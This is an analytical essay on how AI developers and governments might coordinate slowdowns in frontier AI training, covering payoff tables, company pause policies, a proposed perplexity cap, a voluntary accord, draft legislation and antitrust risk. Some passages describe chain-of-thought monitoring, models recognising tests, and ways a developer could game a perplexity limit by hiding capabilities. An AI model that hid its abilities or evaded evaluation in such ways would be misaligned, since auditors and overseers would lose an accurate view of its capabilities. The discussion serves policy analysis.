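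The incident channel could be useful after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Straits Times quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either government could convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

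Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

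The governments have announced no limits on how fast anyone trains a model, so the talks don't count as China matching the American pauses. It's also unclear whether the pauses led to the talks, since both governments had their own reasons to worry about runaway agents and AI-assisted weapons. The military agreement is hard to verify because whether a person actually makes a decision can depend on a software setting that the other side will never see.

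Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump feels free to talk because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, an American slowdown long enough for Chinese models to catch up could also make Trump less willing to negotiate.

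## Which terms make a pause more likely to be matched?

A company can pause regardless of what its rivals do, continue a pause only if they join it, or promise to pause once everyone else has made the same promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without making the length of any pause depend on whether a rival joined.

### What each offer gives a rival

The hardest rival to persuade is one with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs used earlier. In each round, it gets 4 if both companies hold back, 5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The leader has the same payoffs. The table shows total payoffs over two rounds, assuming that a rival that joins keeps its word.

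| What the leader offers | Rival's total if it joins | Rival's total if it races | Leader's total if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pause for two rounds regardless | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| To pause for one round, then continue only if the rival has joined | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| To pause only if the rival does | 8 | 4 | 4 |

An unconditional pause gives a rival no reason to join if it would rather keep going while the leader stops. A rival that prefers mutual restraint, as in the assurance game, can still be persuaded to join. The leader can also begin at once, without negotiating. But the rival may carry on for as long as the pause lasts, as the United States did when Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons.

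A leader can make its pause conditional, continuing it only if the rival joins. A rival that keeps racing then gains an advantage for only one round before the leader resumes. The rival does better by joining, and the leader risks only the first round. This works only if the leader can see whether the rival has joined and the rival believes the leader would otherwise resume.

A known end date can keep a rival from matching a pause. If both companies know the pause will last two rounds, the rival can join for the first and race in the second, for a total payoff of 9. A leader that expects this will race in the second round too. The rival then gets 6 if it joins in the first round and 7 if it races from the start, so it doesn't join. The leader therefore does better to set review dates than to announce an end date.

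Companies risk nothing by promising to pause only if all the others do, but a single refusal then prevents the pause. If five companies are each independently 90% likely to sign, there is a 59% chance that all of them will. Letting the pause start with four signatures raises the chance to 92%, but then every company would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, so that it can keep racing while the others pause.

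Signing such a promise also reveals little about a company's intentions. A company that plans to race can sign safely if it expects another to refuse. If everyone signs, it can still gain by racing in secret, so the promise isn't worth much without inspections.

### What the companies have promised

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company left the details of its promise to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that it would typically act when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

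This could make it easier for a careful leader to slow down, since the leader would have one fewer rival to fear. But the promise protects a project only while it is ahead. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI overtook it, OpenAI would owe it nothing under the charter. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to succeeding. There is no public sign that OpenAI has applied the promise to anyone.

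When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A rival that loosened its safeguards to win OpenAI's customers would gain less under this policy, because OpenAI might loosen its own. This gives rivals a reason not to cut precautions first, but no reason to add any. One careless company could also lead others to relax rules they had been content to follow. And because the clause concerns safeguards on released systems, a rival considering a pause in training can't learn from it whether OpenAI would join.

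In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The change spares Anthropic a sacrifice that would achieve little, since a follower a few weeks behind would soon build a similar model. But it gives very little reassurance to close rivals, who push hardest in patent-race models. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant. If so, its November delay went further than its policy required.

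In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers can build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but rivals can't tell how close Anthropic's leaders are to changing their minds.

### Stopping at a level instead of on a date

Companies could also agree to stop when their models reach a set level of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November in a post on OpenAI's website, where he published the perplexity scores of the company's models, which measure how well they predict text. He asked developers to agree on a first limit and on what they would have to achieve before going beyond it.

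His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had this successor, they could pass the first limit and set another. He also wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to test the arguments that they are safe.

Pachocki expects models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have transformative new abilities, though he doesn't know which ones and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests. AI itself could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and he thinks work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

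A limit of this kind would stop different developers at different times. OpenAI has used a model scoring about 0.76, while Microsoft's published model scored 0.819 on the same test, where lower is better. If the limit were 0.70, Microsoft could improve its score by about 0.12 before it had to stop, but OpenAI by only 0.06. A follower can agree easily, because it gives up nothing until it has nearly caught up. OpenAI would give up more under the proposal if it were in front, but outsiders can't tell whether it is, because Google and Anthropic haven't published comparable scores.

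Nobody can accept the offer yet. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS noted. He also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited by International Business Times.

In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They also argued that progress needs shared standards that don't put the more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A pledge to pause only if everyone does is meant to remove the same disadvantage.

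### Why rivals might reject the measure

Anthropic has a particular reason to be wary of a limit based on perplexity. Its tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Each token is then easier to predict, so perplexity makes Anthropic's models look better than they are and closer to any limit.

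Suppose Anthropic's tokenizer splits the same code into 25% more tokens than OpenAI's. If an OpenAI model scored 0.80, an equally capable Anthropic model would score 0.64. If the limit required developers to stop when a model scored below 0.70, Anthropic would have to stop while OpenAI could continue.

OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. thezvi reported that Microsoft's Suleyman has bits per byte in mind as the alternative unit, which divides a model's total error by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. So the technical problem is probably solvable. Davidmanheim's complaint was partly about manners, since a company that sincerely wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

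A harder problem is that companies could cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would notice that trick at once, but a company could try something subtler. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test, and a company trains its model to give that symbol a one-in-a-million chance wherever it belongs, instead of the usual 50%. The log-perplexity rises by about 0.13, so a model that should score 0.66 scores 0.79 and stays within the limit. Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think auditors would have to review the company's training methods and data. They might also need to train the model further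 to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Developers could also respect the limit and keep improving their models through later training stages, which perplexity doesn't capture. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could most likely build smarter ones despite the limit. A rival that was strong in RL training could therefore sign the agreement and give up very little.

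A limit on finished models also lets companies keep discovering better ways to train them. They could use all those discoveries when the limit ended, or as soon as one company broke it, and thieves could take them in the meantime. Larsen and his colleagues call this an overhang. They point out that most ways of slowing AI create one. If companies move computing power away from research, for example, they can move it back.

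Even so, they conclude that the proposal would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing down. The overhang is harmful on balance only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating, and the companies could amend a first standard once it exists. They support the proposal only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they would favour it much more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

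In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called limits on capability a bad way to slow down and perplexity a bad measure of capability. He would prefer caps on computing power or, failing that, a required delay before companies use new models. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers that stopped at Pachocki's limit might have no agreed way to move past it, and a company that foresaw this would have a reason not to sign.

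### The White House Accord and Amodei's law

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

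Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies did not promise to slow down, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that they may choose their own auditors and tests.

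The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested that they could discuss perplexity as part of that work. The meetings could therefore help them negotiate a shared limit. But a company could leave the Accord without breaking any law, and Amodei, who signed it, wants legislation as well. He argues that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

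Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess a model's risks before they train it, use it internally, or sell it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's 14, before using a more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

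His final rule, as Gupta explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, would let the authorities block a model's training or use if it passed certain capability thresholds without a corresponding improvement in safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic had asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Power to block training would go much further, because a company can gain from a model it never sells.

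A law that made companies wait together would remove most of the penalty for going first. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster, and one company waits 90 days to use it while an equally advanced rival doesn't. The company that waits falls behind by 18 days of work at the old pace. If the model makes research 50% faster, it falls behind by 45 days. At that rate, a company that waited on three new models a year would lose 135 days, more than a four-month lead.

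An outside penalty for racing could outweigh the gain from it. It would also let managers who wanted to slow down tell their investors that they had no choice.

Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could demand more. InfoCom reports that a company that obeyed them would still be liable for harm its models caused. That would give companies some reason to be more careful than the law requires, since extra precautions would reduce the damages they might have to pay.

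An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so Amodei proposes combining it with stricter export controls, which he thinks would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to develop models more carefully. If Qian is right that Washington will never consider its lead large enough, lawmakers may still refuse to use that lead to slow down.

The months before a law took effect could be dangerous because AI companies could rush to train models while they still could do so freely. In October 1958, all three nuclear powers hurried to finish nuclear tests before their moratorium began. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to rush by applying the waiting period to existing models too, or by announcing early that models trained in the interim would have to pass the same tests.

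A rival that expects no law has little reason to prepare for one by slowing down now, and it isn't clear that Congress will pass anything like Amodei's proposal. The Congress that convenes in January will have a Democratic majority, which might improve the chances, but Trump could veto a bill, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

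### What companies may agree among themselves

Companies could agree on a slowdown much sooner than Congress could impose one. In early September, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), three state legislators from New York and Illinois, asked all the frontier developers to agree on one immediately, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They wanted the developers to negotiate a joint framework that third parties could verify, but did not regard it as a substitute for government action.

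On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers. They argue that subscribers get less for their money when companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

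The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's first essay. They say it began in July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories asked the government to support a global effort.

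The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public support for a general idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new model four days after the suit. But the case could discourage companies from negotiating a real agreement, because that would leave much better evidence.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may still slow down by itself, or independently decide to follow a rival's example. The plaintiffs don't object to that, Huamani reports. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts have generally protected joint lobbying since 1961.

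A safety motive may not be enough to protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society said that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that they were limiting a specific danger and not competition in general, but no court has ruled on a joint AI slowdown.

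Even a public offer to continue a pause if rivals join could cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its competitor to collude. An executive had told investors on a conference call the terms on which the company would end a price war. Slowing down for safety is different from raising prices, but a company's lawyers might well advise it to announce an unconditional pause instead. That would be safer legally, but it would give an opportunistic rival less reason to join.

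Amodei wrote in his first essay that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence in its work. The two positions are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its scores or delay a model without consulting anyone, but it would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing with a competitor on how fast to train.

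Companies could reduce that risk by dealing with a government agency instead of one another. Each could tell the agency separately which limit it would accept if its competitors had to accept it too. Once enough of them had agreed, the agency would impose the limit on all of them, including any that refused, and could inspect them for compliance. No company would have to act before its rivals. Congress would first have to give an agency that power, either with Trump's signature or by overriding his veto with a two-thirds majority in each house.
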